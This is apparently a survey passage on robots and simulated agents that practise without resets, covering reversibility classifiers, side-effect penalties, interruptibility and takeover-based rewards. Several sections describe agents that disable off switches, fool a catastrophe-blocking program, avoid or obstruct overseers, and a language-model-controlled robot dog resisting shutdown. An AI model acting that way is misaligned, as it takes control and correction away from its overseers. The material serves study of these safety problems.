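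Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, replaced the hand-designed stand-up controller with a learned one. They trained it in simulation, where they dropped a four-legged robot from about half a metre at random angles. They rewarded the policy for rolling the robot right side up and, once it was upright, for matching a standing pose. On the real robot, the policy got it up after every fall, on grass, carpet, a doormat and memory foam. Getting up was an objective the researchers assigned, and the robot's real-world practice did not change how it did so, because they kept this policy fixed while they trained the walking policies further.

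The robot relied on a scheduler and on people to stay in bounds. The scheduler chose between pacing forward and backward, depending on which would bring the robot closer to its starting point. The robot estimated its position from its own sensors, and the estimate drifted over several attempts. When the robot left the area, a person put it back, though this happened much less often when it learned complementary movements together. After less than two hours on a lawn, the robot could pace steadily in both directions with very few falls.

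### A robot arm that holds the learner up

Falls are a bigger problem for humanoids, which are much less stable than four-legged robots. Researchers usually hang them from a fixed frame, but this limits where they can walk and drags on them as they move. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a robot arm instead. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the shoulders of a 56-centimetre-tall humanoid, which walks on a treadmill to stay within the arm's reach. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard on the ropes, the program stops the attempt, and the arm lifts the humanoid and resets it.

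The humanoid's reward depends only on how close its speed, estimated from the treadmill's, is to a target. The treadmill keeps it in bounds and the arm gets it up, so it isn't trained to do either itself. It also had little room to learn these behaviours, because it started with a walking policy from simulation. Its real-world training adjusted only a short list of numbers that the policy uses as a description of its physical conditions. Twenty minutes of this training doubled how fast it could walk.

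During training, the arm supporting the humanoid normally sinks by 2 centimetres over 50,000 steps, so the robot gradually has to carry more of its own weight. Hu and colleagues also trained it with the arm kept high throughout. Its reward rose very quickly because it took advantage of the support, then collapsed when they tested it with the arm 2 centimetres lower. When they kept the arm low from the beginning, the robot fell often and learned slowly.

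In a later test at a fixed treadmill speed, the vertical force on the arm was about 1 newton for the humanoid trained with gradual lowering and 2.4 newtons for the one trained with the arm high. These are averages over three runs that varied a good deal. Still, the collapse is unsurprising in a learner that had only ever walked with help. The reward for walking at the right speed gave it no incentive to prepare for losing the arm, because the arm was never removed during training. Gradually withdrawing the arm solved the problem, but this was part of a schedule that Hu and colleagues designed by hand, and they note that each new task would need its own schedule.

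### Getting up in order to walk

In *Robot Trains Robot* and the two four-legged projects, something other than the walking policy gets the robot back on its feet. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022; not the Wu who worked on *CRONOS*) instead trained a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand and walk with one policy and one value function. Like MoReFree's agent, the robot trained its policy inside a learned model of the world, without a simulator.

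In a single training run, the robot started on its back and learned to roll over after 5 minutes, stand about 20 minutes later and walk after about an hour. The researchers then kept knocking it over with a pole. Within 10 minutes, it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get back up quickly after hard ones.

Getting up earned the robot points directly and also gave it access to the larger reward for walking. At each step, it could earn up to 1 point for being upright, 3 for holding its joints in a standing position and 10 for walking forward at the right speed. Each part counted only while the robot had mostly achieved the parts before it. The value function covered all three parts, so access to the walking reward could have influenced what the robot learned.

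The robot was rewarded directly for getting up, so testing whether it learned to do so in order to walk would require removing the rewards for being upright and standing and keeping only those for walking. The robot might still learn to get up, or it might never discover that walking is rewarded. An ordinary soft actor-critic learner trained with all the rewards learned only to roll over, so it never reached the stage where getting up would help it earn the walking rewards. Staying in bounds was neither rewarded nor scheduled. When the robot reached the end of the area, a person moved it, taking care to leave it in the same pose.

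The same paper has a better candidate for a subgoal that nobody assigned. Wu and colleagues also trained two robot arms to move objects between bins. An arm earned 1 point for grasping an object, lost 1 for releasing it in the same bin and gained 10 for releasing it in the opposite one. After each success, the arm can earn the reward again by moving the object back, so the task restores itself, and one value function covers the whole cycle.

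Objects in the corners of a bin are hard to grasp. Over several hours, one arm learned to push them out. The other arm's object was tied to its gripper by a string, which it sometimes used to pull the object out of a corner before grasping it. The reward has no term for either movement. Each movement is useful only because a grasp can follow, so it is a plausible instrumental subgoal. Each also restores a state from which the arm can attempt the task.

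The alternative algorithms did worse with the same rewards. They learned to grasp an object and immediately drop it in the same bin, which earns about 0.01 points each time at a discount factor of 0.99. Wu and colleagues think these algorithms needed more experience than the experiment could provide. The algorithms also kept making attempts, because the walls of the bin kept the objects within reach.

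The evidence about the corners comes from watching the arms, without a count of how often they did this or a test of what caused it. Some of the pushes could have begun as failed grasps that happened to free the object. The designers had also attached the string to make the object less likely to get stuck. A grasp could easily follow a push within the planner's horizon of 16 steps, or about 8 seconds for the arm that pushed. Freeing an object for the next grasp takes much less foresight than protecting an hour of practice, and Wu and colleagues don't report that either arm learned to keep objects out of the corners in the first place.

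## Learning when to call a person for a reset

A person who restores the scene for a practising robot also has to notice when the robot needs help, which can mean watching all day for something that happens once an hour. Leave No Trace removed some of this work by calling for a manual reset after its reset policy had failed several times in a row. But a failed reset doesn't mean the robot is stuck, because the reset policy may just be bad. Under a better rule, the robot would call a person only when it can't recover, so it would have to recognise irreversible states.

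*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT (proactive agent interventions), a method that learns from a person's answers to recognise states a robot can't get out of without help.

### How PAINT learns what it can't undo

When the person comes to reset the scene, they also answer questions about whether the robot could still have recovered at particular steps since the last reset. Asking about every step would take thousands of questions. PAINT needs far fewer because a robot that can't recover stays that way until the next reset, so there is at most one moment at which recovery became impossible. The first question is about the middle step. If the robot could still have recovered then, it could also have recovered at every earlier step, so the search continues in the second half. If not, it continues in the first half. Each answer halves the number of steps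 left to search, so 25,000 steps take about 15 questions.

The answers train a classifier to estimate the probability that a state is reversible. When the estimate drops below 0.5, the policy stops controlling the robot. The robot moves at random for a few hundred steps, to collect more examples of stuck states, and then calls a person. A fixed rule rather than the policy decides when to call, so a well-timed call doesn't show that the policy has learned to value future practice.

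The answers also change the robot's value estimates. If an action leads to an irreversible state, PAINT replaces the usual estimate of its value with this number:

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

R_min is the lowest reward the task can give, and ε is an extra penalty. The formula gives the discounted total the robot would collect if it received R_min − ε at every step forever. With R_min at 0, ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that total is −10. The learner doesn't have to discover this value by being stuck for a long time.

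Steps since the last reset haven't yet been labelled reversible or irreversible, so PAINT mixes the usual estimate with the value it gives irreversible states, weighting them by the classifier's prediction. When Xie and colleagues treated the unlabelled states as reversible instead, success at moving a mug to a goal position fell from almost 100% to around 60%.

They also prove a limit on how much reward the classifier's mistakes can lose, but it is too loose to be reassuring, so the evidence for the classifier has to come from the experiments. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and errors of up to 0.01, the limit is 200 points, although the robot can earn at most 100.

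### Whether the penalty assigns the caution

Whether keeping the mug on the table is an assigned objective depends on ε, the penalty for getting stuck. In the mug and peg-insertion tasks, ε was 0.1, and the task reward was 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so getting stuck scored worse than never succeeding. If the designers removed the task reward and kept the penalty, the robot would still have a reason to keep the mug on the table, so keeping it there is an assigned objective.

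In a maze with trenches that the agent can't leave, ε was zero. The agent earns 1 point per step at the goal and nothing elsewhere, so PAINT values a trench at zero, which is what an agent stuck there forever would earn. Without the goal reward, a trench would be no worse than any other place, so the agent avoids trenches only because it can't reach the goal from inside one. That makes avoiding them an instrumental subgoal. But a person told the agent which states were irreversible and the designers set the value of those states, so the agent didn't work this out for itself.

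A simulated running cheetah, which can flip onto its back, is an intermediate case. Its ε was also zero, but part of its task reward is for using little effort, which it could still earn while lying on its back. PAINT gives it the lowest possible reward in that position, so it has slightly more reason to stay upright than it would with the task reward alone.

The formula also assumes that a stuck robot stays stuck, even though a person always comes to reset it. If the value estimate included what happens after the reset, being stuck in a trench would have nearly the same value as a fresh start, and the agent would have little reason to avoid it. Even the maze agent's caution therefore depends on the designers' decision to leave human help out of its value estimates.

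### How much help it needed

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT only in simulation, with five runs per task. For the peg task, they narrowed the table and removed its raised edges so that the peg could fall off.

| Task | What the robot can't undo | Resets | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the end of a maze | Entering a trench | Every 500 steps, whether or not the agent was stuck | 3,260 |
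| Move a mug to a goal position | Dropping the mug outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Insert a peg | Dropping the peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Run at a set speed | Flipping onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

For the mug and the peg, this comes to roughly one reset every 25,000 steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods that could also request resets. These included the *Leave no Trace* algorithm, set to request a reset after one failed return, and a method that estimated reversibility without human labels by learning whether one state usually comes before another. A method that alternated forward and backward policies but couldn't request resets used only 10 and made no meaningful progress. On the cheetah task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a version that received a label at every step showing whether the cheetah had flipped.

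The number of calls levelled off as training went on. That alone wouldn't show that the robot had become more careful, because a robot that fails to recognise when it is stuck also calls less often. Xie and colleagues warn of this problem in environments where the robot first meets irreversible states late in training. In the mug task, at least, the high success rate makes it unlikely that the robot spent much time stuck without calling for help.

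Besides resets and answers, the robot in the mug task was given 100 demonstrations at the start, half of them showing how to undo the task, and 1,000 examples of irreversible states. People might not have to answer so many questions, however. In the maze, asking only when the classifier was unsure cut the number of questions from about 3,000 to fewer than 100, with similar success. Wrong answers reduced success more than asking fewer questions did. When a fifth of the answers about trenches wrongly called them reversible, the success rate was 60%, even with a majority vote over ten neighbouring states.

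### Objects within reach that the robot can't pick up

A person can easily tell that an apple on the floor is lost, but an apple that has rolled behind other objects or to the limit of the arm's reach is harder to judge. Zhang and Weihs (2023), in *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset*, call such states near-irreversible, meaning that the robot, following its current policy, has less than some small chance of reaching a goal within a set number of steps. The same position can therefore be near-irreversible for a robot that has just begun learning and easy for a skilled one, so nobody can list these states in advance.

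Their method looks for signs of stalled learning in the robot's recent history and needs no answers from a person. A robot passes through many different states while it can still move its object around, but only a few once it can't. One version measures how varied the states were over 300 steps and calls for a reset when the variety stays below a threshold for two such periods in a row. Another compares the most recent 100 of the last 600 steps with the earlier ones and calls for a reset if all 100 are close to an earlier state. The versions performed about equally well.

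In the main simulated task, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm had to put an apple on a plate. During training, a single policy received a new random goal every 300 steps, usually without a reset. Resetting every 1,000 steps instead of using the detector gave similar progress per step but took three times as many resets. Resetting every 5,000 steps took about as many resets as the detector, but the robot's success rate was very poor, so the detector's advantage came from the timing of its resets.

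Zhang and Weihs also trained forward and backward policies with an immediate reset whenever the apple fell off the table. These policies learned slightly more slowly, and penalising falls, as PAINT does, made no significant difference. A penalty for falls doesn't discourage the robot from leaving the apple somewhere on the table where it can't pick it up.

In a replication of the peg task, a wider table made this problem worse, and PAINT did much worse on a table of normal width than on the narrow one. A clumsy push that knocked the peg off the narrow table, bringing a person to reset it, left the peg near the edge of the normal one. The robot couldn't pick it up there, but the state was labelled reversible, so the robot got less help.

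### A skilled robot that still lets its peg drift

Earlier experiments left open whether a robot that was already competent when resets became rare would take better care of its objects. Zhang and Weihs tested something close to this. They trained a simulated arm with frequent resets until it succeeded at the peg task nearly every time, then continued training with full resets millions of steps apart. They still reset the scene immediately if the peg fell off the table, so any decline in success had to come from pegs that stayed on the table.

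The success rate fell steadily until the next full reset, then jumped back to nearly 100%. The failures clustered near the table's edge. Although the arm had been good at moving the peg and had plenty of reward to lose, it still let the peg drift to places where the arm couldn't use it.

The scoring probably explains much of this. The learning objective treated the time spent on each goal as a separate episode, so the policy gained nothing by leaving the peg in a convenient place for the next goal. Help came immediately after a fall, so the policy had little reason to stay away from the edge. The learning rate was also low, so the policy may not have had time to adapt. The experiment shows that skill at a task doesn't by itself make a robot look after its objects, but not what the robot would have learned if its value estimates had included later goals.

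### Results in unfamiliar scenes

After training with one apple and one plate, the robot did almost as well when both were in new positions. It also did fairly well with new colours, materials and lighting. With new objects, it succeeded in roughly a tenth of attempts or fewer. Training with more kinds of object raised this success rate somewhat but lowered performance on the easier tests.

The detector probably contributed little to the good results. Zhang and Weihs attribute the robot's success in new positions largely to practising with random goals, and its tolerance of new colours and lighting partly to an image network that others had already trained on many pictures.

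They also trained an agent to find household objects in 60 simulated homes and tested it in 15 others. After 100 million steps, it succeeded 55% of the time and had used 635 resets. An agent with ordinary episodic training succeeded 50% of the time after 2 million resets, and one that had no resets after the start succeeded 34% of the time. Using fewer resets slowed early progress, though. Halfway through training, the agent with the detector succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 43% for the agent with ordinary training.

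The agent only moves around in these homes, so nothing it does is irreversible. The resets therefore helped by giving it more varied experience when it had stopped finding any on its own.

### What a call should cost

In both methods, a rule outside the policy determines when to call a person. A designer could instead let the policy choose, and subtract points for each call. Suppose a robot expects 100 points from a fresh start, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Its object has rolled into a corner, and getting it out would take 60 steps, which would reduce the expected total to about 55. The robot should call a person if the penalty for calling is below 45 points, and free the object itself if the penalty is higher. If the object is on the floor and the robot expects no more points without help, it should call if the penalty is below 100 and stay stuck if the penalty is higher.

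If a robot can call for help without penalty and the help comes immediately, it has no reason to be careful, as happened with the grasping robot. It also has no reason to learn how to free objects, because it can call a person whenever one is stuck in a corner.

A large penalty for calling a person can do more harm early in training. A beginner might expect to earn only 5 points from a fresh start, so with a penalty of 10 points it should never call, and its practice ends the first time it loses the object. If the program instead deducts the penalty automatically for every loss, a robot that loses the object far more often than it succeeds does best by not touching it at all. A penalty that would make a skilled robot careful can therefore stop a beginner from learning, which suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the robot improves. Penalizing every human reset would also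 give the robot a reason to avoid interruptions it did not request.

PAINT avoids part of this dilemma by separating the two decisions. It computes value estimates as if help never comes, which strongly encourages the policy to be careful. Its calling rule ignores the policy's rewards, so the robot doesn't stay stuck to avoid a penalty for calling. The designers instead control how readily the robot calls by setting the classifier's threshold. Xie and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. If the threshold is too low, the robot can stay stuck for a long time before it calls, and if it is too high, the robot can call for too many resets. A threshold of 0.5 worked well in all their tasks. In Zhang and Weihs' method, a lower threshold likewise means fewer resets but more training steps.

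A robot trained with PAINT can still be overly cautious. By the end of training in the maze, the classifier marked everything except the path to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. Xie and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps the agent from exploring places irrelevant to the task, but it would be a handicap if the goal moved.

They also tried a calling rule tied more closely to the robot's own goal, which called for help when the policy's expected reward was low. It made about half as many calls on the mug task, but the final policy was significantly worse. Low expected reward can mean either that the robot is stuck or that it hasn't yet learned what to do.

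### Calling for help on real robots

Real robots have mostly relied on simpler arrangements. In *Don't Start From Scratch*, Walke, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained a real arm that began with skills from earlier tasks and used them both to attempt a new task and to undo it. In one task, each attempt lasted up to 20 steps, and a person reset the scene every 400 steps whether or not the arm was stuck. In theory the method needs no manual resets, but they found that a few were necessary to get the arm out of certain states.

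Researchers were still writing such rules by hand in 2026. Telrandhe and Sharma did so for their arm's calls to a person, and Wu and colleagues did so for their simulated check for lost objects. These rules work when designers can describe a lost object in advance. A rule for a cube that has left the table is easy to write, but a rule for a cube at the limit of the arm's reach would have to change as the policy improves.

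## When preserving the surroundings conflicts with people

In most of these experiments, people were there to help, for instance by putting a lost cube back on the table. But a person may also put the cube in a drawer because they need the table, or stop the arm because it is about to hit a cup. If a robot's job includes restoring its practice scene, a person who puts the cube away undoes its work. A reward for having the cube at its starting point doesn't depend on who or what moved it, so the robot may have as much reason to work against a person clearing the table as to correct for the table's slope.

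### Keeping sushi from a diner

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a way to stop agents from doing needless damage, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest route. Designers can't list every vase in advance, so the method subtracts a general penalty:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, comparison state)

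Here d measures how far the agent's situation is from a comparison state, and β sets the weight given to that distance. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

The obvious choice is to compare the surroundings with the state they were in when the agent started. To show how this can go wrong, Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, moving one square each time the agent moves, and the person eats the sushi if it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent pushes the dish off the belt on the way.

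Without a penalty, the agent left the dish alone most of the time. With a penalty for losing options it had at the start, it took the dish off the belt. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent incurs the penalty if someone eats it. Each penalty was tested with eight values of its weight, β, and the best was kept, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the interference.

Another option is to compare the current state of the world with the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal adds no penalty. Agents trained with this comparison left the person alone.

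The measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, relative reachability, is

d = average over all states x of max(R(comparison, x) − R(current, x), 0)

In its simplest version, R(a, x) is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from state a to state x. Because of the "max", only lost options count.

Suppose a robot is practising with a cube that can be in any of three places on a table or in a drawer that the robot can't open. A person is about to put the cube in the drawer. While the cube is on the table, the robot can still get it to any of the four places, since it can let the person put it in the drawer, but once the cube is in the drawer it stays there.

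| Comparison state | Penalty if the person takes the cube | Penalty if the robot keeps it from them |
|---|---|---|
| The start, with the cube on the table | 0.75 | 0 |
| Robot does nothing; only lost options count | 0 | 0 |
| Robot does nothing; gained options count too | 0 | 0.75 |

If the penalty compares the surroundings with how they were at the start, the robot can avoid it by holding on to the cube or blocking the drawer. The penalty in the second row neither encourages nor discourages interference. That was enough in the restaurant example because the agent had no use for the sushi. A practising robot needs its cube to earn its task reward, so it could still gain by keeping the cube from the person. Only the penalty in the last row discourages it from doing so.

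A test with an off switch gave similar results. The switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled it. Some agents were penalised based on a comparison with what would have happened if they had done nothing. These agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options, but left it alone when the penalty also counted gained options. Agents penalised for departing from the starting state also left it alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible.

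A penalty that compares the outcome with inaction can also lead an agent to undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase reached the end and broke. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and then put it back on the belt, where it broke, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A robot that moves its cube into a tray and then back to the start behaves similarly, and its designers want this during practice. But if someone needed the cube in the tray, the same penalty could lead the robot to move it back out.

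Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for just that one step, then predicting what would follow in each case. On a real table, this would require predicting what the person will do next. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator for this. The method also needs a sensible definition of "doing nothing". In their example, a car on a winding road will crash if the driver does nothing, so the penalty doesn't count coffee spilled in the car. Similarly, a robot hand that does nothing may drop its object.

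*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents a related method, attainable utility preservation, as protection against badly chosen rewards. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, correcting its reward afterwards won't repair the damage. The method therefore penalises the agent for changing how well it could do on a range of other tasks, and works even when the rewards for those tasks are random. In the sushi restaurant, this measure also led the agent to interfere when the comparison was with the starting state, but not when it was with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

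### What a reset policy would do

Krakovna and colleagues group methods that learn a reset policy, including *Leave no Trace*, with penalties based on the starting state, and say that all of these encourage interference. One such penalty, which depended only on whether the agent could get back to the exact starting state, did not cause interference in the restaurant. The agent could never get back to that state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent's behaviour. A practising robot can usually return its cube to the start, so the person wouldn't be protected in this way.

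A reset policy could interfere with people by undoing what they do or by preventing them from doing it. If a person puts the cube in an open tray within reach, the policy will take it out again, just as it does after the robot's own attempts, because that is what its designers reward. To stop a person from taking the cube, the robot would need sensors that register people, enough experience of losing cubes to them, and value estimates that include the reward it misses afterwards. Even a veto on irreversible actions could then encourage interference, because waiting while the person takes the cube would also have a low chance of a successful reset.

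### A robot that learns to stay indoors

A person may also interrupt the robot itself. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. An attempt to carry a box therefore earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting. The person only wanted to keep the robot out of the rain, but the interruptions give it a reason to stay in and sort.

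"Safely Interruptible Agents" aims to have the robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. It treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy, not as an event in its surroundings. When someone presses a button to interrupt the robot, a different policy chooses the actions, such as one that stops all movement or steps back from a cliff. In the training data, those actions look as if the robot had chosen them itself.

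Whether the interruptions then affect learning depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ways to learn a Q-function. After each action, both move the estimate for that action towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (highest Q among the actions available next)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (Q of the action the robot actually takes next)

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the discount factor γ is 0.5. The robot can stay where it is and earn 0.9 points a step, for a discounted total of 1.8. Or it can move to a place where it can earn 1 point a step, for a total of 2, but where someone may interrupt it and force an action that earns nothing. Q-learning values the move at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 however often people interrupt, because the best next action is still worth 2.

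After an interruption, Sarsa uses the value of the forced action, which is at most 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its target is at most 1.5. If the robot is interrupted half the time, the average target is at most 1.75, and the robot learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. A small change to Sarsa solves this by updating with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. Soft actor-critic, which several of the practising robots used, also draws the next action from the current policy.

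The proof that Q-learning is unaffected by interruptions applies only in the limit of endless learning. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true if cubes can fall off the table for good. And the agent must keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions have to leave it some chance of carrying on.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested these algorithms in a gridworld with an off switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone, while standard Sarsa learned to disable it. An evolution strategy, which searches for policies that collect the most reward without modelling individual steps, also learned to disable it.

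In a second gridworld, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained with Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank it, and those trained with the other two algorithms avoided it. In both worlds, something replaced the agent's chosen actions, and the algorithms differed in whether they took this into account. A robot that learns to ignore being stopped could therefore also ignore damage to its motors, if its program records both in the same way.

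### Taking the cube instead of stopping the arm

Q-learning's indifference to interruptions doesn't help the person with the drawer. Taking the cube changes the scene without overriding any of the robot's actions, so Q-learning treats it like any other change in the environment. The same problem arises even in the warehouse example if a person carries the robot indoors, because carrying it changes its position without any action on its part. To avoid the problem, the button would have to make the robot drive itself in.

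Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while it has its cube, and its discount factor γ is 0.99. On each step, there is a 1% chance that a person puts the cube away for good. The robot could keep the cube behind a box, where nobody would take it, but the cramped space would limit it to 0.8 points per step. Leaving the cube in view is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 points, and hiding it is worth 80. Given enough exploration, a robot using Q-learning would learn to hide the cube. If the person only froze the arm instead of removing the cube, Q-learning would estimate the value of leaving the cube in view at 100 points, and the robot would have no reason to hide it.

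Designers could remove the incentive to hide the cube by scoring its loss the way Patil and colleagues score handovers between controllers. If the program stopped recording when the person reached for the cube and added the estimated value of the last recorded state, leaving the cube in view would be worth 100 points again. But the program would have to distinguish a person taking the cube from the robot losing it.

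*Enter the Matrix* (2017) applies a similar idea to an off button. In a gridworld, an agent that people interrupted during training learned to take a detour to disable the button, earning 9,945 points. In the modified version, pressing the button moved the agent into a simulated copy of its world, where it kept collecting reward. The agent then earned 9,967 points, the highest possible total.

But people don't always want a robot to ignore interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as one every night at 2 a.m., which the robot should prepare for as well as not resist. A robot that shared its table with people might ideally put the cube away before they needed the space. If its value estimates left out everything that people did, it would have no reason to learn this.

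### Treating a takeover as a mistake

Some designers deliberately train robots to avoid interruptions. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) does this without any reward for the task itself. A person watches the robot and takes control when it goes wrong. The step just before the takeover earns −1, and every other step earns 0. The idea is that people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. For example, when a safety driver brakes just before a collision, the takeover indicates that something went wrong earlier, even though it doesn't show the car how to drive.

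They tested this on a real seven-jointed arm that worked from camera images, with a person taking over through a 3D mouse. The first task was to fit a peg into a matching hole with a 1.5-millimetre tolerance. The arm reached a 100% success rate after six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes including resets. On the second task, unfolding a cloth by hooking it and pulling it open, it reached 95% after seven rounds.

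The method depends on people stepping in at the right times. In simulation, Luo and colleagues replaced the person with a program that usually took over when its own action looked sufficiently better than the robot's. On a scale where a reference expert scores 100, a simulated hand that turned a pen averaged 78 and a two-legged walker averaged 104. When the program took over at random instead, the averages fell to 35 and 67.

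*Q-OIL* (2026) measured how well real people correct robots. Eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and their movements were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person. Luo and colleagues' method doesn't need good corrections, but some of the poor ones may have come from people stepping in when the robot was doing fine. In those cases, the method's penalty would discourage good behaviour.

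A robot trained this way gets its highest possible reward, zero, by never triggering a takeover. In the peg and cloth experiments, working well was almost the only way to do this. A mobile robot might also avoid takeovers by practising in another room, waiting until the supervisor looked away or blocking access to the controls, and it would get the same reward as for doing the job properly. Luo and colleagues' theory doesn't cover such behaviour, because it assumes that the chance of a takeover depends on how good the robot's action is compared with the expert's.

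People also intervene for reasons unrelated to the robot's mistakes. Suppose someone takes the cube because it is time to go home, and the program counts this as an intervention. The robot's last movement then earns −1 even if it was good. If people come at random, this only adds noise. But if they take the cube only when they can easily reach it, the robot can reduce the penalty by keeping the cube out of their reach. If they pick up only cubes that are in their way, the robot learns from the same penalty to leave their path clear. People would intervene less often in both cases, so a drop in interventions wouldn't show which behaviour the robot had learned.

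Designers can limit this incentive by combining a small penalty with a task reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before a takeover, with the largest share on the last one. It also limits the total penalty in episodes with many takeovers, so that avoiding people can't become more important than succeeding at the task. In a simulated running cheetah, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) found that larger penalties made the trained agent safer but reduced its reward.

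Another option is to learn from the corrections. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, a system that stores the person's corrective movements with its demonstrations and practice data. But leaving out the penalty can create the opposite problem. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) trains a simulated driver with a guardian that takes over when it drives dangerously. The paper warns that if takeovers go unchecked, the driver may always choose dangerous actions so that it collects the reward while the guardian drives. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) adds a mild penalty on the first step of each takeover to prevent this dependence.

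### What practising robots have done around people

No published case appears to show a practising robot obstructing a person, but the reset-free experiments probably would not have revealed such behaviour. The robots practised alone, sometimes overnight, or with people who stepped in only to help. Many of their policies received only the robot's joint readings or an object's position, so they couldn't have learned to respond to an approaching person.

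Robots can undo what people have done to objects. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), researchers deliberately disturbed a robot that had learned to pick up a spoon. When a person moved the spoon, or it fell into a bowl, the robot went after it and tried to grasp it again, succeeding in 80% of the disturbed trials. The researchers counted this as robustness, which is reasonable when the person is only testing the robot. But the robot might well have responded the same way to someone who actually wanted the spoon.

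Some learners have also found ways around their overseers in simulation, including the gridworld agents that disabled their off switches. *Trial without Error* (2017) trained agents on video games and gave them a negative reward for each catastrophic action it blocked. According to Langlois and Everitt, one of these agents learned to produce situations that fooled the program doing the blocking.

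In the closest physical case, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown. The dog wasn't learning a task through practice, though. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes a similar earlier result, in a virtual environment, to a misguided attempt to finish the task under ambiguous instructions.

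A fairly simple direct test would be to train a robot on task reward alone while a person takes its cube away at random moments, but only when the cube is on the left half of the table. A second robot could train in the same way, except that its program would score each removal as though practice had continued. If only the first robot learned to keep its cube on the right, the likely reason would be the reward it lost when the person took the cube away.

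## Simulated agents that preserve their surroundings without being told to

When a practising robot looked after its objects, its designers had usually rewarded it for doing so or built a mechanism that did it for the robot. Better evidence that such behaviour can appear without designers building it in comes from a few simulations published between 2018 and 2020. Their agents kept ball games going, cleared blocks and steered around pits, often without any reward for doing so. It is less clear whether they protected their surroundings because this let them keep earning reward or because it let them keep learning, and the two don't always coincide.

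### Agents rewarded for failed predictions

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, without using the game scores. The only reward was for curiosity, which they defined as the error in a prediction:

reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the image on the screen at step t, and aₜ is the agent's action. The network φ condenses an image into 512 numbers, and the network f predicts what those numbers will be for the next image. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted numbers and the actual ones. Because f keeps training, a scene the agent has seen many times earns very little reward, so the agent does better by finding something less familiar.

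This reward can never be negative, so it is hard to tell whether an agent stays alive out of curiosity. If the learner counts no reward after the agent dies, every extra step alive can only add to the total. Burda and colleagues point out that a constant reward of 1 point per step is enough for a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. With a negative reward, the agent will try to end the game as quickly as possible.

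They therefore removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. When the agent died, the game restarted and the learner's estimate of future reward continued into the new game, so death was just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

The agents avoided restarts anyway, because each one took them back to an opening they had seen many times. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks grows more complicated as the ball knocks bricks out. Losing the last life restores the uniform wall, which the agent can predict well.

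Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step in the later part of a game and 0.2 points per step in the opening, which takes 100 steps to get through. At a discount factor of 0.99, dying and returning to the opening reduces its expected total from 100 points to about 49. If dying took it to a level it had never seen, it could gain by dying. Burda and colleagues didn't compare these two cases, which would have tested their explanation directly.

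Burda and colleagues compared curious agents with agents that acted at random. Agents trained with the better of the two main versions of the curiosity reward scored higher than random agents in 75% of the Atari games. In others, such as Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often raises the score because game designers reward players for reaching new things. Curious agents' survival could also depend on game design, since designers decide that a dead player goes back to the beginning.

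Burda and colleagues had curiosity-driven agents that shared part of one network play both sides of two-player Pong. The rallies became so long that the game emulator reached a limit, began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the paddle controls. Against the built-in opponent, episodes kept getting longer after the score had levelled off, so the agent was prolonging play rather than trying to win. In a juggling task with one paddle and two balls, the agent learned to intercept the balls, and the researchers tracked its progress by the number of bounces.

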